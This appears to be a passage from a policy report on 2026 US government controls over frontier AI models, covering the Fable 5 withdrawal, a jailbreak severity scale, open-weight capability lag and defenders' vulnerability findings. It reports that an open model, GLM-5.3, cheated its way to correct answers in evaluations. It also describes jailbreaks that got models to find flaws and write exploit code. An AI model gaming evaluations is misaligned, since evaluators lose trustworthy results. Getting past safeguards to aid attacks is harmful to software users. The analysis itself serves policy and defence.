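These agreements differ from the executive order mainly in what happens after a test. CAISI evaluates models and does research, while the NSA director's decision under the order puts a model in a category with its own early-access procedure. CAISI is also a civilian body, and its agreements cover AI capabilities and security in general. Under both the agreements and the order, developers can release a model whatever the testers find.

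The US government can withdraw a model even after helping to test it before launch. In the weeks before Fable 5's release, Anthropic had the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations attack the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. The US government withdrew the model three days after launch.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. The government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive that barred foreign nationals from using either model, and it switched both models off for all customers.

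On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic no longer needed an export licence for Mythos 5 but was still coordinating with the government about restoring it to other partners, including foreign ones, so officials kept some informal influence over access after their legal order had ended.

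The directive was an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS uses such a letter to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular item, and the requirement can take effect immediately, without public consultation. An ordinary export rule applies to every company that sells a given type of product. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed this letter, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*. He relied partly on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach a foreign military intelligence service.

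Anthropic could still legally have applied for licences to serve foreign users, but this was hardly practical for a product with hundreds of millions of users. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, whose access to controlled technology counts as a "deemed export" under US law.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. A billing address shows where a customer lives, but not their nationality. Business accounts are harder to check because many employees may share one, and the business may have built Fable into a product for its own customers. Anthropic might have built a system for checking passports with more time, but the order took effect immediately, so a rule about foreigners also cut off Americans. Even the encryption controls of the 1990s did not do that directly. Mythos 5 had a small number of known users, which probably made it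 easier to restore.

### The evidence on both sides

The Amazon researchers had used prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that Amazon executives and NSA reviewers raised concerns about jailbreaks and about the models reaching the wrong people. Amazon was a credible source, since it was a partner in Anthropic's programme for defenders. But the directive gave no details of the security concern, and by the evening of 12 June officials had described their evidence to Anthropic only verbally.

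Anthropic tested whether other models could do the same. Its older Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws described in the Amazon report. Every model it tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the code for the one exploit. Anthropic had earlier described the flaws it saw in a demonstration as minor and already known.

This is good evidence that the withdrawal took little away from attackers, who could have used any of these models instead. But it doesn't fully answer the government's worry, because a bypass that lets users find easy flaws might also let them find hard ones that only a Mythos-class model can find. Officials could reasonably want to rule that out before leaving the model online. Anthropic replied that the technique unlocked only one borderline behaviour, which its safeguards blocked as a precaution.

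CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the withdrawal and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. CAISI and BIS both belong to the Commerce Department. If Anthropic's account is accurate, CAISI thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had led BIS to withdraw the model. CAISI may have reached that view only after the order, so officials didn't necessarily ignore it, but this suggests they acted before they had finished checking.

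To resolve the dispute, Anthropic worked with the government on the new classifier, which blocks nearly every use of the technique but also blocks a larger number of harmless requests. Anthropic had considered the behaviour harmless, so it accepted a worse product for what it saw as a small gain in security. The classifier probably did more to give officials a reason to lift the order than to improve security.

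Anthropic argued in a statement on the day of the withdrawal that nobody can yet prevent every jailbreak, so recalling models over narrow ones would halt nearly all launches in the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. The argument about narrow jailbreaks is persuasive only if someone can distinguish them from serious ones, and in June the government and the companies had no agreed way to tell them apart.

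### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic announced its jailbreak severity scale when the export controls ended, while it was drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The table shows what makes a jailbreak score low or high on each of the four criteria.

| Criterion | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take the user beyond existing tools? | Weaker public models can do the same | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
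| Breadth | How many kinds of attack does it help with? | One narrow task | Many different targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work turns it into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many attempts | One prompt, on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can someone get hold of it? | It takes specialist knowledge | It is already well known online |

The Amazon bypass shows why the method of combining the four scores matters. On Anthropic's evidence, it would score low on capability gain and breadth. But asking a model to read code and fix the flaws takes little skill, so the bypass might score fairly high on ease and discoverability. Averaging the four scores would make it look moderately serious, even though it gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic gives a score of zero to finding the Log4Shell flaw today, which suggests that a jailbreak with no capability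 gain should score zero however easy it is to use.

For the worst jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are already using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirmed their severity. It also set up a team to watch for reports around the clock and a programme for outside researchers to submit jailbreaks.

A shared scale would have given both sides something specific to argue about in June, but it might not have settled the argument. Capability gain depends on which other models the assessor chooses for comparison and how hard they try with each. A developer that scores jailbreaks of its own product also has an incentive to score them low. The scale doesn't bind the government, which can still act on a jailbreak that companies consider trivial.

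### GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June, the day the government approved the partial return of Mythos 5, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol, its most capable model at the time. OpenAI had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities in advance. According to its announcement, the company began with a limited preview for a small group of partners because the government asked it to.

The Stack cited a Bloomberg report that 20 partners used the model through Amazon's cloud service. OpenAI said their participation had been "shared with the government". The Next Web (2026) relayed a stronger claim from Bloomberg, that the government was approving access customer by customer. The Next Web called this the first launch of an American frontier model under a government-managed access list.

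OpenAI began releasing Sol to the public on 9 July, after the administration approved it, according to Quartz (2026). The 13-day preview also delayed two smaller models, Terra and Luna. Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already public, and cost half as much. Delaying Terra can't have kept much capability from attackers, unless its lower price made large attacks more practical.

In the same announcement, OpenAI objected to this kind of government process becoming the long-term default, saying it kept the best tools from users, defenders and partners abroad. The company presented its cooperation as the best way to get the models to more people soon.

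No law required OpenAI to wait. But the Commerce Department had shut off a rival's two best models two weeks earlier, and its controls were still in force when OpenAI announced the preview. A company in that position has a strong reason to agree to a government request, even if nobody threatens it. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes the administration's system as de facto licensing. The description fits GPT-5.6 well, because the public launch waited for the government's approval even though the executive order authorises no such requirement.

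The table compares the ways in which federal officials have influenced access to these models.

| Method | Who acts | When | Is it binding? | Effect on public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | CAISI and the developer | Before and after release | No power to stop a release | None directly |
| Executive Order 14409 | NSA's director and other officials | Before trusted partners get the model | No | The developer decides |
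| Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | After release | Yes | Fable 5 offline from 12 June to 1 July |
| Request about GPT-5.6 | The administration | At launch | No | Public release delayed by 13 days |

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the executive order's framework by its deadline of 1 August. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration would not disclose the contents, although OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The order makes the cyber test and its threshold secret, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the order does not classify the framework. The White House therefore chose to withhold it.

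On 4 August, White House staff went through the document with invited companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Other companies, researchers and allied governments had to guess at its contents. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner.

People briefed at the meetings described some of the terms to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026) reports that the framework defines a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and limit its own employees' access. Officials from several agencies would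 take part.

The limit on employees could matter a great deal because developers often use a new model for their own work long before they sell it, and most release rules don't cover that period. An unreleased OpenAI model was partly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. The limit would apparently cover this internal use, but only for up to 30 days and only if the developer volunteered.

Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to their final form. Results from a near-final model are more useful because they apply to what the public will get. But a developer with a launch date and waiting customers has little time to fix a serious problem and more reason to argue that it is minor.

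The reported definition leaves out open-weight models, although the order's text refers to AI models in general. This exemption is odd because a check before release is most useful when nobody can recall the model afterwards. The framework also does nothing about Chinese open models, whose makers have no reason to seek US approval. "This was never going to be the right tool" for those models, one policy adviser said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

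American open-weight developers disagree about whether the exemption helps them. It spares them a review that their larger competitors face, but Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that some fear customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. Most had no chance to raise this with officials, because the administration largely left open-source developers out when it previewed the framework, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Stan also reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published.

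Even the companies at the August meeting had trouble using the document, because officials didn't let them scan or photograph it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that they were working largely from memory and still didn't know who would review their models. One source said the definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling companies they would know one when they made it. The framework also had no process for publicly reporting incidents that a model causes before its release, such as the one at Hugging Face. The European Union, by contrast, requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

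The framework was still unpublished in mid-September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and Conner reported the same on 13 October.

### Secrecy and outside assessors

There are good reasons to classify the cyber test. Publishing hacking tasks carries the usual risks, and a developer that knew the exact threshold could adjust its model to score just below it. The results would also show foreign governments which attacks the NSA considers hard and which it expects AI to make easy.

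A hostile government gains little from knowing most of the framework, including how long a review lasts, which officials run it, what a hospital must do to qualify as a trusted partner and how a company can object to a decision. Publishing those rules would help small developers and defenders, who otherwise depend on what larger companies choose to tell them. The administration could publish revisions as models improve, though it might worry that published terms would be harder to change.

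Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) accepts a classified test but objects to how much authority the NSA's director has. In Liu's reading, the director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The order's wording is slightly ambiguous, because several agencies develop the test together and the "determination" assigned to the director could mean setting the threshold, judging a particular model, or both.

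Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as assessors, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a security centre run by the nonprofit MITRE. These centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with classified work. Their contracts restrict outside business, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when outside assessors examine cloud services for government use.

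This would probably improve the technical quality of the test. But the centres are less independent of the government than of the companies, because they already work for the agencies that run the review. They might tell the NSA that a task was poorly designed or that a score didn't support a conclusion, but they would be less likely to dispute a decision that officials badly wanted. An extra assessor would also use up part of a review that lasts at most 30 days.

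Liu's other proposal would be easier to carry out. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A regional power company could then see whether it qualified and what it needed to change, without the government revealing anything about the test. Published criteria would also make it easier to notice if officials favoured large or politically friendly firms.

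### Proposed laws

Congress could replace these improvised arrangements with the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight of frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, told Nolan that this work belongs in an agency the public can see and question, not inside the national security system. The bill would reverse the order's choice of the NSA director as the main decision-maker. A civilian agency would still need the NSA's help to judge the most advanced attacks.

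Another bipartisan proposal, a discussion draft released the same week as the executive order, would create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Developers generally prefer one national rule to many state ones. States lose more from having their laws overridden if the national rule is weak or voluntary.

Anthropic wrote its own draft bill and circulated it privately in Congress until Politico published it on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that, under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators who test models would not need a licence. The draft would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough"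 and promised to rewrite. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

A court hearing would address Anthropic's complaint in June that the government had acted without showing its evidence. But a standard that requires a risk to be both "imminent" and "catastrophic" is hard to meet. Based on what is public about the Amazon report, the government would almost certainly have failed to meet it for Fable 5. It might also fail to meet it for a much more dangerous model that had not yet harmed anyone. Requiring a serious risk instead of an imminent catastrophe, with a quick hearing after an emergency order, would give officials more room to act early and still make them defend the decision.

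Any of these bills would also have to deal with export controls. The Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline with only a letter to one company, and it could do the same even after a new release law passed, unless Congress limited that power too.

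## What happens when others reach the same capability

US officials can't stop a company in another country from publishing a model as good as an American one, whatever powers Congress gives them or takes away. Once that happens, restricting the American model no longer keeps the capability from the people officials worry about, but it still burdens lawful users and costs the seller business. US export law has a formal test for this situation, and the US rules for private imaging satellites have included a similar one since 2020.

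### The foreign availability test

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, a company that has been denied a licence has 90 days to argue that the buyer could get a comparable item from a foreign source. Any person or company can also ask the bureau (BIS) at any time to remove a control altogether. Technical advisory committees can claim foreign availability for items in their field, and the Secretary of Commerce can open an assessment without a claim.

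A claim has to meet four conditions:

- The country in question makes the item or can get it from a third country.
- The source is outside US jurisdiction.
- The foreign item is of comparable quality. It must have the characteristics that put the American item on the control list, and it must resemble that item in function, technical approach, performance, maintenance, service life and anything else that mattered to the purpose of the control.
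- There is enough of it to make the US control ineffective. For a country such as China or Russia, this means enough to meet its military needs.

A foreign machine tool that cuts less precisely than the American one would probably fail the quality condition, and one from a workshop that makes only three good ones a year might fail the quantity condition. Evidence can be as ordinary as a sales receipt, a catalogue or a report that someone saw the item at a trade fair. BIS usually wants several kinds for each condition.

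The Secretary has four months to decide on a company's claim. If the claim succeeds, the department lifts the licence requirement or grants the licence, unless it has a separate foreign policy reason to refuse. When it lifts a control, it also lifts the national security controls on similar but less capable items. The President can keep a control despite foreign availability, but the government must then negotiate with the supplying country to cut off the supply. This override lasts six months, or up to 18 if the President certifies to Congress that the negotiations are making progress, and the control ends if they fail.

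The regulation is outdated and still lists Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, NATO members since 2004, as controlled countries alongside Russia and North Korea. It covers only national security controls and excludes the commercial encryption that President Clinton moved to the Commerce Department's list in 1996.

The foreign availability process would have been little help to Anthropic in June 2026, even if it covered the order against Fable 5. Anthropic had shown that several other models could find the flaws in the Amazon report, but only one of the models it named, Kimi K2.7, was foreign. Matching Fable on a few easy flaws also doesn't make a model comparable in quality. Quantity would be easy to prove for an open-weight model, because people can copy a single download freely, although each copy still needs chips to run on. But the government lifted the order after 18 days, long before a four-month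 assessment would have finished.

### Three tiers for satellite images

A private company needs a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department, to operate an imaging satellite from the United States. These licences used to limit how sharp the images could be. Until 2014, American companies couldn't sell most customers images with a resolution finer than 50 centimetres, meaning that each pixel covers a 50-centimetre square of ground. The government then allowed resolutions as fine as 25 centimetres.

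In May 2019 NOAA proposed rules that would have classified satellites as "low risk" or "high risk". The Pentagon was especially worried about radar satellites that can track targets on the ground. Breaking Defense's *Commerce Slashes Restrictions on Remote Sensing Sats* (2020) reports that the draft would have limited the resolution of radar images to 25 centimetres and banned companies from sending radar data outside the United States. American companies could still have sold sharper radar images than foreign companies offered at the time, but the ban would have made it hard to find foreign customers.

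The final rule, NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), dropped the two risk categories. The Space Review called the result a surprising turn in the industry's favour. NOAA now assigns each satellite to one of three tiers by comparing the raw images it would produce with those already on the market.

| Tier | Who else can supply substantially the same images | Main conditions |
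|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sources that NOAA doesn't license, such as foreign companies | Few |
| 2 | Only other companies with NOAA licences | The company must also obey temporary orders to limit its imaging |
| 3 | Nobody | As in Tier 2, and the government can add temporary conditions |

The rule sets no general limit on the resolution of satellite images. It also bars the government from adding conditions to a licence after issuing it, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Releases New Regulations to Support U.S. Leadership*. A company can therefore build a satellite without worrying that officials will later limit how sharp its images can be.

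This works better than the export procedure in two ways. First, the government compares each satellite with its competitors when the company applies, so the company doesn't have to be refused and then collect trade-fair reports. Second, the restrictions on a new capability expire. According to Ground Based Space Matters' *NOAA’s Changes to its Remote Sensing Requirements* (2020), the temporary Tier 3 conditions last one to three years and give the government time to adapt its own operations. The armed forces can use that time to learn to hide things from the new sensor, which they would eventually have to do anyway as foreign satellites improve.

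A similar rule for AI would be harder to apply. Officials can compare two satellites fairly simply by their resolution, but one AI model may be better at finding flaws and another at turning them into attacks. Officials would first have to decide how to measure whether a foreign model had caught up.

### How to measure the lag

Evaluators usually measure the lag by taking an open-weight model, finding the closed model it matches, and counting the time between their release dates. Their answers differ because they use different tests and define a match differently.

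The best open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, according to the research group Epoch AI. The group compared models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. An earlier study by the group, covering 2023 to October 2025, found a gap of three months.

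The length of the lag depends on how "significantly" is defined. Epoch recalculated the index from random resamples of the test scores, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the reruns. This test is lenient on open models. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April, scored 151.6 on the index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so a simple comparison puts Kimi K2.6 at least five months behind, but the uncertainty in the two scores is larger than the difference between them. When Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the average lag grew from four months to six.

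The choice of test matters as much. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of its model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and several evaluators compared it with closed models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a public index of general ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used a statistical model that estimates each task's difficulty and each AI model's ability together. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short hacking tasks and a smaller number of simulated networks, in which a model must carry out a long attack by itself. Each lag in the table is the time from the closed model's release to GLM-5.2's.

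| Evaluator | What the test covered | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | General ability | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | Cyber skills | Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4.3 months |
| CAISI | General ability | GPT-5.2 | 6.1 months |
| UK AISI | Long attacks on simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | 6.7 months |

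So the same model on the same day was three to seven months behind. The institute considers its result for long attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer test networks than short tasks. But a real break-in is a long attack, so the larger lag may be more relevant. A study summarised in 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452* instead measured how long human experts would need for the tasks a model can do. It put GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, 5.7 months behind on offensive cyber work.

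Open models also tend to do worse on private tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of roughly 4 to 6 months on the public ones and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. Epoch suspects that open-weight developers tune their models harder for public tests. CAISI saw a similar pattern with GLM-5.2. Z.ai described the model as roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but it did much worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written itself. The gap between public and private tests may also help explain why CAISI (2026) put another open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about 8 months behind, while the British institute found a lag of 5 months on its short tasks.

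The most recent estimate for cyber skills is from October, when Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. The British institute had reported that the gap narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026. Barry's higher figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again, since it comes from a different test.

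All these figures compare the models' capabilities, but an attacker also cares whether a model will refuse to help. CAISI tested the closed models with their external safeguards off, but the public gets them with the safeguards on. GLM-5.2 didn't refuse any of the ten tasks CAISI used to test whether its safeguards would block attack development. Someone without vetted access may therefore get more help with an attack from an open model that is six months behind than from the public version of the best closed one. The open model may also be cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, the British institute estimated the cost per task at $6.12 for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Opus 4.6, based on the developers' advertised prices.

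### Anthropic's forecast and GLM-5.3

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic forecast that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. That period began on 2 December 2026 and runs to June 2027.

OpenAI had arguably reached the same capability before Anthropic made its forecast. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete one of the British institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. By October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on Epoch's general index, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. OpenAI and Google both host their models and put safeguards on them, so whether the part of the forecast that most worried Anthropic came true depended on open-weight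 developers.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July, was the first serious candidate to match the best American models' cyber capabilities, but it fell well short. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on a 32-step attack against a simulated corporate network (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, but the network had no defenders and included a deliberate way in.

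GLM-5.3 came much closer to the same capability. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that on 14 August, Z.ai warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation. This staged release had a single, very short stage, after which Z.ai published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and alter them.

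Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote for Anthropic in September 2026 that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived" (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Like Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks without human help. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic sells the Claude models, so it benefits from this comparison, but CAISI had also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

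It is less certain whether GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview. Mantell and Stewart compare it with the best closed models of "6-7 months ago". Counted from October, that means March or April, when Mythos Preview appeared. Counted from GLM-5.3's announcement in August, it means January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. An outside test by the security laboratory Irregular also makes GLM-5.3's high scores look less reliable. The model succeeded at some multistage attacks but broke its instructions in other evaluations, and *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how it reached some answers by cheating.

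If GLM-5.3 belongs to the Mythos class, the first such model with weak safeguards arrived about three months after the forecast, half Anthropic's lower figure. It is too early to judge the claim that "many" companies would have one. By early December, OpenAI and Google had strong hosted models and Z.ai had an open one. That is probably too few to count as many, but the forecast period has six months left.

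### Whether weaker models can find the same flaws

A weaker model might still do enough damage if it could find the flaws that made Mythos Preview famous. That ability is hard to test fairly, because a tester who shows the model the faulty lines and asks what is wrong with them has already done most of the searching.

A programmer described a more careful method in *Will It Mythos?* (2026), a post on the blog "I've done some things". He collected nine flaws that Anthropic had credited Mythos with finding, and took the last version of each program before the flaw was fixed. He believed all nine had become public after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised them. He used Anthropic's Opus 4.7 to check that a strong model could recognise each flaw when told where to look, then set up a test in which other models had to find the flaws without that hint.

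Several models could identify all nine flaws when he pointed them at the flawed code. This shows that lesser models can understand the flaws, but not that they would have found them. A model that works through a large program piece by piece must also rule out thousands of harmless functions, so even a low rate of false alarms could bury the real flaw. Nine flaws is also a very small sample, and the vetting removed any flaws that Opus couldn't recognise, where Mythos may have had its biggest advantage.

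Finding a flaw is also only the first part of an attack. In CAISI's July results on ExploitBench, which tests the later steps using flaws that are already known, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the best models reached it in about 20. A cheap open model may be nearly good enough for a defender who only needs to know where the flaw is, but an attacker needs the later steps too. GLM-5.3 matters more than its predecessors because it can often complete those steps as well.

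### China's draft export controls

The lag depends heavily on a few Chinese companies choosing to publish their weights, and the Chinese government may want more say in that choice. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreign customers' hosted access to a model through a website, app or API. The US order against Fable 5, by contrast, restricted hosted access.

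The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and Beijing couldn't recall GLM-5.3 anyway. The exemption follows the same logic as the foreign availability test but is much simpler to apply, because nobody has to prove that a rival product is equally good or plentiful.

New open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). If officials approve nearly everything, the lag will hardly change. If they hold back the models with the strongest hacking skills, closed American models could keep their lead for longer, and both attackers and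 defenders who rely on Chinese models would be left with weaker ones.

### Futility and delay

One could conclude that restriction is pointless because equivalents always appear, or that it is worthwhile because it provides a few months' delay. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the first is mostly about the period after an equivalent appears and the second is mostly about the period before.

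Once others have an equivalent capability, the case for restricting the older one is weak, because releasing it adds less risk than before and honest users are still going without it. Astronomers, for example, went without the military's work on laser guide stars for six years after others had published the idea. The equivalent has to be close enough in capability, though. Releasing Mythos Preview without safeguards in June on the grounds that GLM-5.2 existed would have been a mistake, because GLM-5.2 scored less than half as high at building attacks.

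The value of delay is harder to judge, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits Lambert's argument from early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month when he made that argument, and he saw little sign of the predicted disaster. October then brought a wave of critical flaws in widely used software and a rise in reported break-ins, and people called it "Black October". At the end of the month he still largely held his view but was nervous about it, and he conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period.

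The quiet September and the bad October are both weak evidence about the harm from wider access. A rise in disclosed flaws can mean that defenders are doing their job and finding more of them. The quiet after GLM-5.3's release doesn't show that an earlier leak would have been harmless. By September, selected defenders had been working with Mythos Preview for five months and had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, a head start that Lambert's comparison leaves out.

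The delay was still short, with a little under five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. It also protects only those who install the fixes. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. A published fix can therefore help an attacker with an open model until users install it.

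That makes a delay of months valuable for software that its owners can repair and update within months, but much less valuable for a hospital device that is updated every few years. It is also a reason to give each restriction an end date, as the satellite rule does for new sensors, and to review it sooner if a rival reaches the same capability early. By the same logic, GLM-5.3 should have narrowed the cyber limits on Fable, because Anthropic's July rules tied those limits to what other widely available models can find.

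## What defenders gained from early access

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to give defenders more time to harden their systems (Nolan, 2026). Defenders had nearly five months before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, a model with roughly similar hacking skills. Making software safer required finding each flaw, verifying it, telling the maintainers, writing a patch and getting users to install it. AI made finding flaws very fast. Companies that could repair their own code probably benefited substantially, but open-source maintainers patched only a small share of the flaws that Anthropic found in their projects.

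### What partners found in their own software

By 22 May, the roughly 50 partners in Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser. According to Anthropic, that was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found in version 148 with an older model.

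In October Anthropic gave a much larger total for the partners, at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams*, 2026). That total covers every level of severity, so the fairer comparison with the 10,000 is the more than 33,000 flaws rated high or critical, although about 150 more organisations had joined Glasswing in June.

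Only some partners answered the survey behind these figures. Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher, but that is a guess, because partners with little to report may have been less likely to answer. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that fewer than half disclosed how many flaws they had patched, which makes it impossible to calculate what share of the 129,000 they fixed.

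Public records give indirect evidence that large companies were fixing more software flaws. Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity flaws that 21 notable organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, listed in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities. The total was about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July, compared with a monthly high of about 490 before Mythos Preview. Vendors usually publish an entry when they have a fix, so most of these flaws probably had patches. In September Microsoft fixed roughly 972 flaws in one monthly update, a record according to Schneier's *Entries Tagged "vulnerabilities"*.

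Not all of the increase can be attributed to Glasswing. OpenAI's Daybreak programme was helping defenders in the same months, and some companies used models from both developers. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks, which used both, estimated that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Companies were also spending much more on looking for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

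### From a suspected flaw to a patch in open-source code

Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and counts those results separately. The table shows the flaws at each step. The May column covers only flaws that the model or a reviewer rated high or critical, while the November column covers all severities and comes from the dashboard where Anthropic (2026) tracks its reports.

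| Step | High or critical, 22 May | All severities, 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by a model | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 75 | 629 |

By May, reviewers had assessed 28% of the 6,202 flaws that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed 91% of these as real but agreed with the high or critical rating for only 62%. If the rest were similar, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would be that severe. Maintainers also gave lower ratings than Claude. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at published findings that both had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

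By November, reviewers had checked only 17% of the findings and confirmed 94.2% of those. The confirmed findings include bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because an attacker can't normally reach the faulty code. The share of checked findings that were both new and useful to a maintainer is therefore lower than 94.2%.

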